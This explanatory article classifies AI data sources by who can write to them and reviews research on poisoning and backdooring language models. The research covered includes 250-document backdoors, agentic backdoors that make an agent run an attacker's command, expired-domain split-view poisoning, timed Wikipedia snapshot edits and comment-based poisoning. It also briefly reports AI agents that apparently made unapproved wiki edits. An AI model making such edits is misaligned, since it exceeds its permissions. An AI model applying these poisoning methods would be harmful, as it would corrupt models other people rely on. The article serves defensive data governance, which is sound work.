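# Classifying AI training and retrieval data sources by who can write to them

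## What does it mean to classify a data source by who can write to it?

Write-access classification sorts an AI system's data sources by who can change them. It is part of data governance, the rules an organisation uses to decide what data to take in and how far to rely on it. Developers train language models on very large collections of text, much of it copied from websites, and many finished systems also look up documents while they answer. Outsiders can edit a good part of both the training text and the documents.

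In August 2026 vandals edited the Wikipedia biography of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Google's AI-powered search and the panel of facts beside its results then reported that Altman was dead, until Google and Wikipedia stepped in, according to OECD's *Google AI System Displays False Death Report of OpenAI CEO* (2026). (That account is an entry in an incident database with a machine-written summary, so its details deserve some caution.)

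The false death reached Google's users through retrieval. A *retrieval corpus* is the set of documents that a system searches when it answers and places in the model's input, such as the web for a search engine or a company's files for an office assistant. The same sentence could also have entered a *training corpus*, the text from which a model learns its parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. Developers often work from a *snapshot*, a copy of a source at one moment. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance led by the US National Security Agency, points out that Wikipedia publishes one twice a month. If the false death had been on the page when a snapshot was taken, every developer who downloaded that snapshot would have received it, and repairs to the live page would not have changed the copy. Whether it then reached a model would have depended on its *inclusion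 probability*, the chance that content survives crawling (automatic downloading), extraction and filtering and enters the corpus.

*Data poisoning* means placing content in either kind of corpus in order to change what a system does. A vandal who only wants to annoy Wikipedia's readers is not, strictly, poisoning data, though the result may look the same. Poisoned training data can also give a model a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For example, someone might plant pages in which a rare string of characters always precedes praise for one piece of software. A model that learned the pattern could pass every test that lacked the string. Removing a poisoned page from a retrieval corpus keeps it out of later answers, but what a model has learned from poisoned training data stays in its parameters until somebody retrains or alters the model.

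A *source* is a place somebody takes data from, such as a website, a wiki, a code host or a company that sells data. A source has often taken its data from another source, called its *upstream source*. A *vendor dataset* is one that a developer buys, licenses or commissions from a third party, and it may have several upstream sources that the developer never sees. The *writer population* of a source is everyone who can add to or change its content, whether or not its owner wants them to. For example, Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales said in June 2026 that the encyclopedia would not let AI edit entries directly, according to *维基百科联合创始人* (2026), in which IT之家 relayed his remarks from the news agency AFP. *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026), from Bot Mutiny, reports that in October the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, said AI agents it believes OpenAI operated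 had made unapproved edits to its wikis, though not on pages visible to general readers. A list of Wikipedia's writers based on its policies would have left those agents out. A source's *write-access class* is its category, based on its writer population and the checks on what those writers submit.

### Who may read, and who may change

Write-access classes record who may change a document, which bears on what security engineers call *integrity*. Most organisations that classify data instead use labels such as public, internal, confidential and secret, which record who may read a document and protect its *confidentiality*. NSA recommends a scheme of this second kind, with categories based on sensitivity and an AI system's output generally classified at the same level as its input.

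In *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a MITRE report for the US Air Force, Kenneth Biba explained why one label cannot control both who can read data and who can change it. His example was a database of interstate transport routes. Many unimportant programs need to read it, so it should be open to every reader, but it must also be protected from tampering because military logistics depends on it in a national emergency. The secrecy rules of the time let a program read objects at or below its own level and write to objects at or above it. If the database had been put at the lowest level, every program could have read it, but the programs with the least clearance could also have changed it.

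Using one label for both secrecy and integrity does not work in general, because the two impose conflicting constraints (Ray 2018, lecture slides, Colorado State University). Secrecy forbids information from moving from high to low and integrity forbids it from moving from low to high, so no information can move between levels.

The two labels also combine in opposite directions. *Kairos* (2026) describes a security layer for AI agents, programs in which a language model takes actions such as sending mail. In its scheme, combining a trusted value with an untrusted one gives an untrusted result, while combining a public value with a sensitive one gives a sensitive result. If an assistant merges a confidential memo with a post from a public forum, the result is as confidential as the memo and should be trusted no more than the post.

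### Biba's levels and the low-water mark

Biba's model divides a computer system into *subjects*, the active parts such as running programs, and *objects*, the passive parts such as files. Each has an integrity level. A program's level depends on how far the organisation trusts its user not to sabotage information. A file's level depends on how much sabotaging it could harm national security, on a scale borrowed from military secrecy: "confidential" for damage, "secret" for serious damage, and "top secret" for exceptionally grave damage. A level can also include compartments for areas such as logistics or budgets, so two levels can differ without either being higher.

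An attacker can corrupt a trusted file directly, by writing to it, or indirectly, by writing to something that a trusted program will read. MITRE's report compares the direct attack to an assault with a knife and the indirect one to poison hidden in food. A simple rule that no subject may change an object above its own integrity level stops the direct attack. But a trusted program that reads a stranger's file can still copy its content into places where the stranger has no permission to write. Low-integrity data must therefore not flow into high-integrity objects, even through a trusted program. Training-data poisoning is an indirect attack because the poisoner never touches the model and the developer's own software brings the text in.

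One remedy is Biba's *strict integrity* policy, under which a subject may read only objects at or above its own integrity level and change only objects at or below it. A training run with a high level could then never read the open web, so most language models could not be trained at that level.

The *low-water-mark rule* permits the reading and lowers the label. Write i(s) for the level of a subject and i(o) for that of an object. After s reads o, the new level of s is

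i′(s) = min( i(s), i(o) )

and s may then change only objects at or below that new level.

Suppose an office assistant starts at level 3 and there are three documents. Document A holds the firm's expense rules, which two finance managers can change with a colleague's approval (level 3). Document B is a staff wiki page that any employee can edit (level 2). Document C is a thread on a public forum (level 1).

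| Step | Calculation | Highest level of anything the assistant writes next |
|---|---|---|
| Reads A | min(3, 3) | 3 |
| Reads B | min(3, 2) | 2 |
| Reads C | min(2, 1) | 1 |

After the third step, the assistant can no longer amend the expense rules or the wiki page. Its next summary gets level 1 even if it quotes nothing from the forum, because the rule sets the level by what could have influenced the text, whether or not it did.

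*The correction runs on a different clock*, by the blogger onyxdigital, recounts how DuckDuckGo's AI answer tool combined a Reddit hoax, a fabricated local news site and a genuine report of a rabies death in Ohio in June 2026, and displayed the claim that Donald Trump and JD Vance had died of rabies. The answer was false even though one of its three sources was genuine.

Biba also proved that the rule holds along chains of any length. Suppose one program reads o₁ and writes o₂, another reads o₂ and writes o₃, and so on to oₙ₊₁. After reading, each program's level is no higher than the level of what it read, and it may write only to objects at or below its own level. So i(oₙ₊₁) ≤ i(o₁), and no amount of copying or summarising raises a text above its original level. A forum post may well pass through a web crawl, a published dataset and a vendor before a developer pays for it, but under this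 rule it still ranks no higher than a forum post. *ClawMMU* (2026) applies this idea to the stored memory of AI agents, giving whatever an agent derives the lowest authority among its inputs.

According to MITRE's report, the policy is rather disagreeable in practice because levels can only fall. A program that reads one bad file can lose the access it needs to do its work, and the only remedy is to restart it. Biba also considered letting the levels of objects fall, but thought this variant ill-suited to computer systems. Careless use would lower everything to the lowest level, and the policy would reveal improper changes without preventing them.

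Someone auditing a corpus, though, mainly needs visibility. Biba described an unenforced version for audits, in which each object's label gives the lowest integrity level of any information that could have gone into it. Write-access classification of AI data is closer to this than to the enforced policies. According to lecture notes from Purdue University, once an object's level can fall, that level represents quality rather than importance. "Quality" here can only mean freedom from possible contamination. A single audit label for a whole corpus is not very informative, since one open forum would put millions of guarded documents in the lowest class. This is a good reason to label individual sources and documents.

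*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) allows an integrity label to be a set of users rather than a number. The natural reading is that combining two documents means taking the union of their writers. If Ana and Ben can change one document and Ben and Chidi can change the other, all three could have shaped the result. Such a label lists the writer population directly, which works well for a shared folder. Ranked classes are more practical for a website where anyone may register, because there is no useful list of its writers.

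In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), David Clark and David Wilson allow outside data to join the trusted data if it goes through a procedure that someone has certified to either turn it into valid data or reject it. Their model also separates duties, so the person who certifies a procedure may not run it.

Designers of AI agents have also needed a way to upgrade untrusted data. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) points out that if a privileged model may never see untrusted content, any task that depends on such content is impossible, so it adds an "endorsement channel" across the boundary. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) raises the authority of a memory only when at least two independent parties corroborate it. Independent here means that the parties use separate authenticated channels or belong to separate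 administrative domains. An upgrade is only as reliable as the check behind it, and NSA warns that subtle malicious edits can look valid to human reviewers.

### Four questions that people run together

Under Biba's definition, a system has integrity if one can trust it to follow a well-defined code of behaviour, whether or not the code is good. A document that only one careful person can edit may still have been wrong from the start. Where data came from, who could have changed it, whether it is true and whether its use is lawful are separate questions, and a good answer to one does not guarantee a good answer to another.

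| Case | Where did it come from? | Who could have changed it? | Is it true? | Is its use lawful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An accurate Wikipedia article | Known, with a public edit history | Almost anyone | Yes | Yes, on the terms of its free licence |
| A hoax on a journalist's own news site | Known | The journalist | No | Depends on copyright law and permission |
| A payroll file that a thief leaked | Known | Two clerks, then the thief | Yes, if the thief left it alone | Probably not |
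| An unsigned list of boiling points, copied across many sites | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | Unclear |

Ben Black runs a community news site called Cwmbran Life and publishes an invented story every 1 April. In 2020 he wrote that the Welsh town of Cwmbran had set a world record for roundabouts per square kilometre, and within a day he updated the article to say that it was a joke. TechSpot reported that in 2025 he found Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, presenting the story as fact. Black was authorised to write to his own site, so controls on write access would not have stopped him. *New sources of inaccuracy*, a scholarly commentary on AI errors, describes another case in which the same Google feature cited an April Fools' satire about microscopic bees that power computers.

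Black's hoax also shows how a text's recorded origin can mislead. A more prominent publication picked the story up as news and refused his request to take it down. A developer who copied the text from that publication would have recorded a respectable source, and the record might never have mentioned that the story came from Cwmbran Life.

That record is the data's *provenance*, which covers where a piece of data came from, who made or changed it, and what they did to it. RAND's *Data Provenance* adopts a similar definition from IBM and treats such records as a safeguard for AI systems generally, because a system that relies on unverified or manipulated data risks harmful output. Provenance concerns who changed the data, while the writer population is everyone who could have changed it. The two were confused the day after the false report of Altman's death. The press reported that someone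 had vandalised a second AI executive's Wikipedia biography, and that Google's panel had again shown a death date for a living person. The blogger onyxdigital checked the article's edit history and concluded that the vandalism had not happened. This is a personal blog, but the edit history is public and anyone can repeat the check. If the blogger is right, vandals could have edited the article but none had, and the date in Google's panel, if the panel did show one, came from somewhere else.

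## How little text does it take to change a model?

Strangers can write to some part of almost any large training corpus, but how much that matters depends on how much they would have to write. Suppose a corpus holds 260 billion *tokens*, the words and word fragments that a language model processes, and 1% of them come from a forum where anyone can post. If an attack needs 0.1% of the corpus, the attacker has to write a tenth of the text the developer takes from that forum, and the moderators would probably notice. If it needs 250 documents of about 1,700 tokens each, the attacker has to write only about 1/6,000 of that text.

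If an attack needs a fixed share of the training data, a larger dataset is harder to attack, and a developer can take a little text from many open sources without much risk. If it needs a fixed number of documents, adding clean text gives no protection. Almost any source that strangers can write to is then big enough for an attack, and who can write to it matters much more than its size.

### Measuring poison as a share

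Researchers at first measured poison as a share of the corpus. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) pretrained language models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of them poison. *Pretraining* is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of a huge and mostly unchecked collection of text. The researchers then gave the models clean *post-training*, which uses example conversations and preference ratings to turn a raw model into a helpful and harmless chatbot. They tried four attacks.

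| Attack | Needs a trigger? | Effect after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Make the model write gibberish | Yes | Survived, in up to 100% of answers |
| Make the model repeat the private text in its prompt | Yes | Survived, and was stronger in larger models |
| Make the model comply with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable loss of safety, though answers often broke down |
| Make the model prefer one product, or believe a false fact | No | Survived as a consistent bias |

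Zhang and colleagues repeated the gibberish attack at lower rates, down to 0.0001%, or one token in a million. The attack clearly worked at 0.001% and above, and 0.01% did about as well as 0.1%. But every model was trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so 0.001% always meant one million poisoned tokens. These results therefore cannot show whether an attacker needs to poison a certain share of the training data or a certain number of tokens.

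### The experiment with 250 documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, separated the two. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using a fixed amount of computing well, so the smallest model received 12 billion tokens and the largest 260 billion. They also trained the two smallest models on half and on double the usual amount.

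They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in each corpus and trained three models for every combination, 72 in total. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a fixed trigger phrase, then random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger.

They compared the *perplexity* of what the models wrote with and without the trigger. Perplexity is high when each token is improbable given the text before it, as in gibberish. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

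The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The backdoor also appeared at similar points in training, after the models had processed similar numbers of poisoned documents.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The table shows what share of each corpus that is, and how many documents an attacker would have needed if success had depended on their share of the corpus rather than their number. The last row is a hypothetical corpus, far larger than any in the experiment.

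| Corpus | Share that 250 documents make up | Documents needed to match their share of the smallest corpus | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% | 250 | about 7,100 |
| 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% | about 5,400 | about 155,000 |
| 10 trillion tokens | 0.000004% | about 208,000 | about 6 million |

For the largest model, 250 documents were enough, though it would have needed about 5,400 if the effect depended on their share of the training data. Those 250 documents all have to reach the corpus, so an attacker may have to place many more. If each document had a one in twenty chance of being included, for example, the attacker would need to place 5,000.

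The number of poisoned examples needed may stay constant because clean data does little to dilute a backdoor, or because larger models, which learn from fewer examples, make up for the dilution. If the second explanation is right, a fairly small model trained on a very large corpus might be harder to poison. Souly and colleagues found some evidence against this, since halving or doubling the clean data for the two smaller models made little difference. They also varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples while *fine-tuning* an 8-billion-parameter model, which means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset. Here the backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, and its success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the same result. However, they did not try a hundredfold change in clean data during pretraining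 with the model's size held fixed, which is the test a developer would most want to see.

The number 250 applies to one behaviour and one kind of document. The team also taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger, by resuming its pretraining from saved checkpoints. In one test, the backdoor became strong after four batches made up entirely of poison, or about 4,000 samples at 1,024 per batch. Packing the poison so densely made each sample less effective, so a more natural spread might have needed fewer. For a given attack, though, the number of poisoned samples needed stayed nearly constant as the clean data grew.

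### What is left after later training

Souly and colleagues mostly tested raw models, which users rarely encounter. Further pretraining on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. Their pretraining backdoors did not survive the simpler post-training they tried, and the researchers did not test more realistic post-training. Anthropic's announcement of the study also limits the finding to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviours.

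This seems to conflict with the gibberish attack in the 2024 experiments, which survived post-training even at one million poisoned tokens. The format of the poisoned text may explain part of the difference. Zhang and colleagues wrote theirs as conversations between a user and an assistant, which resemble the text a chatbot processes in post-training and in use, while the 250 documents were ordinary texts that turned into gibberish.

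Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and then used clean data to train each into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. The poison was meant to make the agent run a command of the attacker's choosing when it met a trigger. (Their paper lists Souly and colleagues' study among those in which backdoors survived post-training, which is not what that study found.)

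At a poison rate of 0.1%, the backdoor survived, and larger models were more vulnerable to the same amount of poison. When the trigger was a kind of text that occurs naturally in users' requests, the 4-billion-parameter agent, the largest of the three, issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. When the trigger was a rare string, the largest agent's rate was only 10.5%.

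The poison did not affect ordinary performance. On standard benchmarks, the poisoned and clean 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% and 58.3%, respectively, after pretraining. On tasks without the trigger, poisoned agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of samples.

This attack needed much more text than the gibberish one. A rate of 0.1% is about 500,000 of Hu and colleagues' documents. When they cut the poison to 2,500 documents, the rare-string trigger still worked on 1.4% of prompts, again counting a prompt if any of 32 attempts succeeded. Those documents were short and held about 500,000 tokens, a little more than Souly and colleagues' 250 documents, which reliably produced gibberish in raw models. An attacker who wants a harmful action that survives post-training may therefore need far more than 250 documents.

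The low-rate results are noisy and come from single runs. A corpus with twenty times as much poison gave a lower success rate, 0.8%. Every model was also trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so this experiment, like the one from 2024, doesn't show whether the count for this behaviour stays constant as a corpus grows.

All of these pretraining experiments used models of 13 billion parameters or fewer. Hu and colleagues expect the danger to be at least as great in the much larger models that leading companies train, because attack success rose with model size across all the models they tested. That is a reasonable guess, but the largest model they tested had only 4 billion parameters.

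### When clean data makes the poison work

Another problem with relying on clean data to dilute poisoned data is that adding clean data can create the backdoor, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in some cases in *Homeopathic Learning*.

Researchers told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a second copy of the model, fine-tuned on them alone, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users without the instruction. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72.0% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned other names or no name. Training for longer on Michael's lists alone did not have this effect.

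Clarke and colleagues explain it with a regression model. In a simplified form, let *a* be how strongly the model links German to the task of writing number lists, and *b* how strongly it links German to the name Michael. Every poisoned example has both features, so the poison alone tells the model only that

a + b = 1

Many pairs of values fit, and training tends to put most of the weight on *a*, which has no effect when the user asks for a short story instead. The clean examples have the task without the German, so they push *a* towards 0. Then *b* has to be close to 1, which makes the name a trigger.

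With the training set fixed at 30,000 examples, the share of German answers peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the examples were poisoned and fell to zero when all of them were. The effect was strongest when the clean examples closely resembled the poisoned ones, and unrelated clean data weakened it. The effect also required a minimum number of poisoned examples. A similar experiment used old-fashioned bird names to give a model a 19th-century manner. In that experiment, 600 poisoned examples among about 20,000 clean ones produced the manner in 77.3% of responses to the trigger, and 100 produced it in 7.7%.

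These experiments fine-tuned models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, and pretraining may behave differently. But they show that a developer could test a supplier's dataset by training a small model on it alone, see nothing unusual, and then unknowingly create the backdoor by mixing the dataset with clean data of the same kind.

### Effects that depend on the rate

The number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor seems to stay constant as the training set grows, plausibly because a good trigger hardly ever occurs in clean text. Almost everything the model learns about the trigger therefore comes from the attacker, and adding clean documents does little to counteract it.

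General damage to a model's quality follows a different pattern. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a controlled share of the training tokens and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. If ε is the share of poison and Δ the relative rise in perplexity, their results roughly fit

Δ ≈ C εᵃ

where C and the exponent *a* depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. The damage therefore shrinks as the share shrinks. Going from the 12-billion-token corpus to the 260-billion-token one cuts the share of 250 documents about 22-fold. With an exponent of 1, the damage would also fall 22-fold, and with an exponent of 2 it would fall about 470-fold. This is only an illustration, since Halder and colleagues used higher rates than the backdoor studies did and say that very low rates need more experiments.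 Still, someone who wants to make a large model worse at everything probably has to write a great deal.

It is less clear whether shifting a model's beliefs takes a fixed number of poisoned documents or a fixed share of the training data. The preference attack in the 2024 experiments needed no trigger and would have affected anyone who asked about the topic, but Zhang and colleagues tested it only at a rate of 0.1%. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found that, at a given rate, the shift before fine-tuning was about as strong in larger models as in smaller ones, though the larger models kept less of it after fine-tuning. The larger models trained on more text, so the same rate gave them more poisoned documents, and the shift therefore seems to depend more on the rate than on the count. But model size changed as well,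 so settling the question would take an experiment that holds the number of poisoned documents fixed while the corpus grows.

Whether an attacker can change a model's belief probably depends on their share of the text *on that topic*. A corpus contains a huge number of statements that Paris is the capital of France, so 250 pages that name another city would be far outnumbered. Very little text discusses the number of roundabouts in Cwmbran, so a few pages by one person could be most of a model's training data about it. For obscure topics, then, a small number of documents might be enough to change a belief too, even in a very large corpus.

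## Who can write to the web pages, wikis and datasets used for training?

An attacker who needs only a few hundred poisoned documents still has to get them into a corpus. Most training text comes from web pages, and a single page can have several kinds of writer. The owner can change the whole page, and so can anyone who buys the domain after it expires. Visitors can add comments, and companies can place advertisements. On a wiki, editors can also change the text. Anyone with a key to the account that published a dataset can change the dataset.

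Two teams measured how much of this material an outsider could change. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) covers lapsed web addresses and Wikipedia. Graf and colleagues (2026) studied comments and advertisements.

### Website owners

The owner of a website can write anything on it at any time and can send different pages to different visitors. A program that requests a page sends a *user agent*, a line of text that names the browser or crawler. The owner can set up the server to send back different pages depending on this line.

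Carlini and colleagues bought expired domains that appear in image datasets and logged the requests they received. 77% of the requests had the same user agent string, that of a Firefox version from February 2020. The most popular tool for downloading such datasets, img2dataset, hard-codes this string. Few people still browse with a version that old, so a domain's owner could send a poisoned image to nearly everyone who used the tool and the original image to everyone else.

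A page's owner could also use a script to hide a sentence from human readers but not from Common Crawl, a non-profit that copies a large part of the web and publishes the copies. Common Crawl stores the page's code, including the sentence, before any scripts have run. A browser runs the scripts first, and they can add or remove text, so a script could delete the sentence before a reader saw it.

Neither team measured how often owners use these tricks. A reviewer who checks a source by opening it in a browser would miss both, so a developer who wants to know what a site contributed has to look at the stored copy.

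### Buyers of lapsed domains

Many datasets list the web addresses of their material instead of including the material itself. LAION-400M, a dataset for training models that connect pictures with words, lists about 400 million image addresses, each with a caption. Storage costs, privacy and copyright discourage maintainers from distributing the images. Anyone who trains on such a dataset downloads the images from the original websites, perhaps years after the maintainer compiled the list.

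The list of addresses stays the same, but the content at each address can change. Carlini and colleagues call the attack that exploits this *split-view poisoning*, because the maintainer saw one image at an address and the later user receives another.

The easiest way to take over an address is to buy its domain, the part that names the website. Owners rent domains and have to keep renewing them, and when they stop, anyone else can buy them. In May and again in August 2022, the team looked up every domain in ten datasets, each time from two data centres, and counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed. They then checked which expired domains a registrar was offering for sale. The table shows four of the datasets.

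| Dataset | Released | Images on expired domains | Images that $1,000 could buy control of |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |

At 2023 prices, an attacker could control 0.01% of LAION-400M, about 41,000 images, by buying lapsed domains for no more than $60 a year. The cost is this low because some of these domains host many images, and the attacker can start with those that cost least per image.

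Older datasets generally have more lapsed domains, but new datasets are vulnerable too. The team checked COYO-700M on the day it was released and found that $1,000 would already have bought enough lapsed domains to control 0.1% of it. Its makers had taken nearly a year to collect the addresses, and some of the domains had lapsed in the meantime.

The attack only affects people who download the images after the takeover. To find out whether anyone still did, the researchers bought six domains from each dataset. They counted a download only if a single internet address requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on those domains, and if at least half of its requests to the domains were for images in the dataset. Even by this strict rule they counted more than 800 downloads in six months, all of which they could have poisoned. (They sent back an error message instead.)

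An attacker who buys a domain can't change the captions, which are in the published list, but can choose domains by caption. To teach a model that a certain photograph shows an apple, the attacker buys domains whose images already have "apple" in their captions and replaces those images with the photograph. Carlini and colleagues simulated this on their own copy of LAION-400M, with 1,000 replaced images per target, or 0.00025% of the dataset. The trained model gave the wrong label to 60% of the targeted photographs. In a second test, they tried to make the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion flag harmless pictures as explicit, and succeeded for 90% of the targets.

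The researchers found no sign that anyone had carried out such an attack. In Conceptual Captions 3M, they looked for domains with more than ten images where both the owner and the pictures had changed. They found one, which belonged to a speculator who was showing an advertisement. The search was harder in LAION-400M because about 175 million images had changed within months of the release. They inspected a few thousand of the domains involved and saw nothing malicious, but a small attack would be easy to miss among so many harmless changes.

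### What a hash protects

The proposed defence is a *cryptographic hash*, a short fingerprint computed from a file. Any change to the file gives a different fingerprint. The maintainer computes h = H(x) for each original image x and publishes h beside the image's address. A user who later downloads x′ from that address keeps it only if H(x′) = h.

This stops split-view poisoning completely, but it throws away a lot of good data. Carlini and colleagues had the original 2018 images from Conceptual Captions 3M and downloaded them again in 2023.

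| Images | Number |
|---|---|
| In the original dataset | 3.3 million |
| Still online in 2023 | 2.9 million |
| Still online with a matching hash | 1.1 million |
| Still online with a different hash | 1.8 million |

A strict hash check would have rejected about 62% of the images that were still online. Cropping, resizing or re-encoding a picture changes its hash, whether a website or an attacker does it. Perceptual hashes tolerate small changes of this kind, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to match the original's hash.

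After the team's warning, the maintainers of six datasets, including LAION-400M, published hashes of their images, and the team added an option to img2dataset to check them. The check remained optional for LAION-400M because, according to the team, many people prefer an accurate model to a secure one. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes. Published hashes help only if the download software checks them. Two older face datasets had hashes from early on, but the team found that only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset checked them.

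The conference's reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard protections are missing, and so reveals no new weakness. The researchers replied that every large dataset of the previous decade lacked those protections. The reviewers have a point about the technique, but a classification of sources has to reflect the protections each dataset actually has.

A hash also protects only against changes made after the maintainer visited the page, so an image that was already poisoned by then still gets in. If the dataset has hashes and the user's software checks them, the people who can write to it are those who controlled each page on the day the maintainer visited. Without the check, they also include everyone who has taken over one of those pages since.

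### Wiki editors

Wikipedia's editors usually remove vandalism within minutes, so a malicious edit made at a random time probably won't end up in a training corpus. Wikipedia does not allow developers to crawl the live site, so they download its regular snapshots. But an attacker who knows when an article will be copied for the snapshot can edit it just beforehand. Even if editors revert the change within the hour, it stays in that snapshot permanently. Carlini and colleagues call this *frontrunning*.

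The timing was easy to predict. Wikipedia made its English snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs worked in parallel, each copying a block of articles in order of their ID numbers, and the whole job took nearly a day. Wikipedia published the starting time, and the programs ran at about the same speed each time. If t₀ is when a snapshot starts and tᵢ is when it reaches article i, then

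tᵢ ≈ t₀ + (tᵢ,prev − t₀,prev)

where "prev" marks the times from the previous snapshot. An article that was copied nine hours into the last snapshot will probably be copied about nine hours into the next.

Wikipedia did not publish the time at which each article was copied, but the team worked it out from the edit histories. If a snapshot contains an edit from 14:10 but lacks one from 15:00, the article was copied between those times. Neighbouring articles narrow the interval, because the programs copied them in order. These estimates were off by at most 27 minutes on average, and predictions for the next snapshot were mostly within 30 minutes of the time the team later reconstructed. Given both errors, an attacker could place an edit within about an hour of the copying. About 32% of the edits that Wikipedia's editors reverted had stayed up for longer than that.

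An edit can fail by coming too late, after the article has been copied, or too early, so that somebody reverts it first. For every article the researchers calculated

(chance that nobody has reverted the edit yet) × (1 if it comes before the copying, 0 if not)

and averaged the results. With the best choice of lead time, the average was 6.5%. They describe this as the share of Wikipedia an attacker could poison. In other words, about one well-timed edit in fifteen would get into the snapshot.

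An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned articles would therefore have to make about 3,800 edits in one day, and Wikipedia would probably block the accounts long before that. Changing what a model learns about one obscure subject is much easier, because the attacker needs only one poisoned article, perhaps one that few people watch, and can try again at every snapshot.

Some of the assumptions behind the 6.5% estimate lower it, and others raise it. The team assumed the worst case for the attacker wherever a copying time was uncertain and allowed only one attempt per article. But they chose the best lead time with hindsight and ignored blocks and limits on how fast an account can edit. They made no malicious edits themselves, and instead estimated how quickly editors react by searching 18 months of edit history for words such as "revert".

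Smaller Wikipedias are often more exposed, mainly because they take less time to copy and the timing of the copy varies less. Of 35 other languages, 22 were easier to poison than English. The estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Datasets for these languages also tend to rely more on Wikipedia.

Carlini and colleagues proposed two defences. Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order, which would force an attacker to keep a bad edit in place for the whole day. Editors took 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism, so this would protect about 90% of articles (1 − 2.5/24). Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot back for a day and apply any corrections that trusted editors made in that time. The team estimated that editors make 50% of their reversions within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the delay would cut the vandalism left in a snapshot to about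 a fifth. Neither defence would catch an edit that looks reasonable to a human.

Researchers at the Wikimedia Foundation acknowledged the problem before the paper came out. The paper's 2024 version reports no change to the snapshots.

### Commenters

A commenter controls only a small part of a page, but a great many pages have comments. Graf and colleagues used a method they call HalfLife, which multiplies three probabilities, to estimate how much of the web is open to commenters.

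| Condition | How they measured it | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | Signs of comment software on 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl release | 0.034 |
| The comment gets into the extracted text | Replaced real comments in stored pages with poison, then ran the extraction software | 0.719 |
| The page survives filtering | Ran the published filters of Dolma 3 | 0.055 |

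0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

The Allen Institute for AI filtered pages in stages to build Dolma 3, the open corpus for its Olmo 3 models. Of the pages with poisoned comments, 28.8% passed simple rules about things like length and repetition. Of those, 40.4% passed a test for English, and 47.1% of the pages that remained passed a quality classifier.

The filters score whole pages, so a comment's content makes little difference. One comment that got through claimed that gravity does not exist in Australia. Pages with their original comments survived 7.2% of the time, and the researchers consider the difference from pages with poisoned comments insignificant. They also asked GPT-4.1 to improve poisoned comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, but survival did not rise significantly.

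An attacker who wants *n* poisoned documents in the corpus has to try *n/p* pages, where *p* is the inclusion probability. For 250 documents, that is about 190,000 pages. But most of those pages have no comments, which an attacker can see without posting anything. If the attacker tries only pages with comments, the number falls to 250 / (0.719 × 0.055), or about 6,300 posts. This assumes that every post gets through and that the crawler returns to the page.

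It is also uncertain whether 250 comments would have the same effect as the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' backdoor experiment. Those documents averaged 1,680 tokens, while the comments here averaged 37.5 words.

### Is the comment route bigger than Wikipedia?

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is more than Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, which is 0.067%. In their introduction they give the inclusion probability as 0.15%, without explaining the difference. The comparison depends on the first of their three probabilities, for which they count every page with comments as one where the attacker can post.

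They also counted how many such pages let people post without an account, and the answer was 84,429 out of 372,883, or 22.6%. If the attacker uses only these pages, the inclusion probability falls to

0.0013 × 0.226 ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%

which is less than half of Wikipedia's share.

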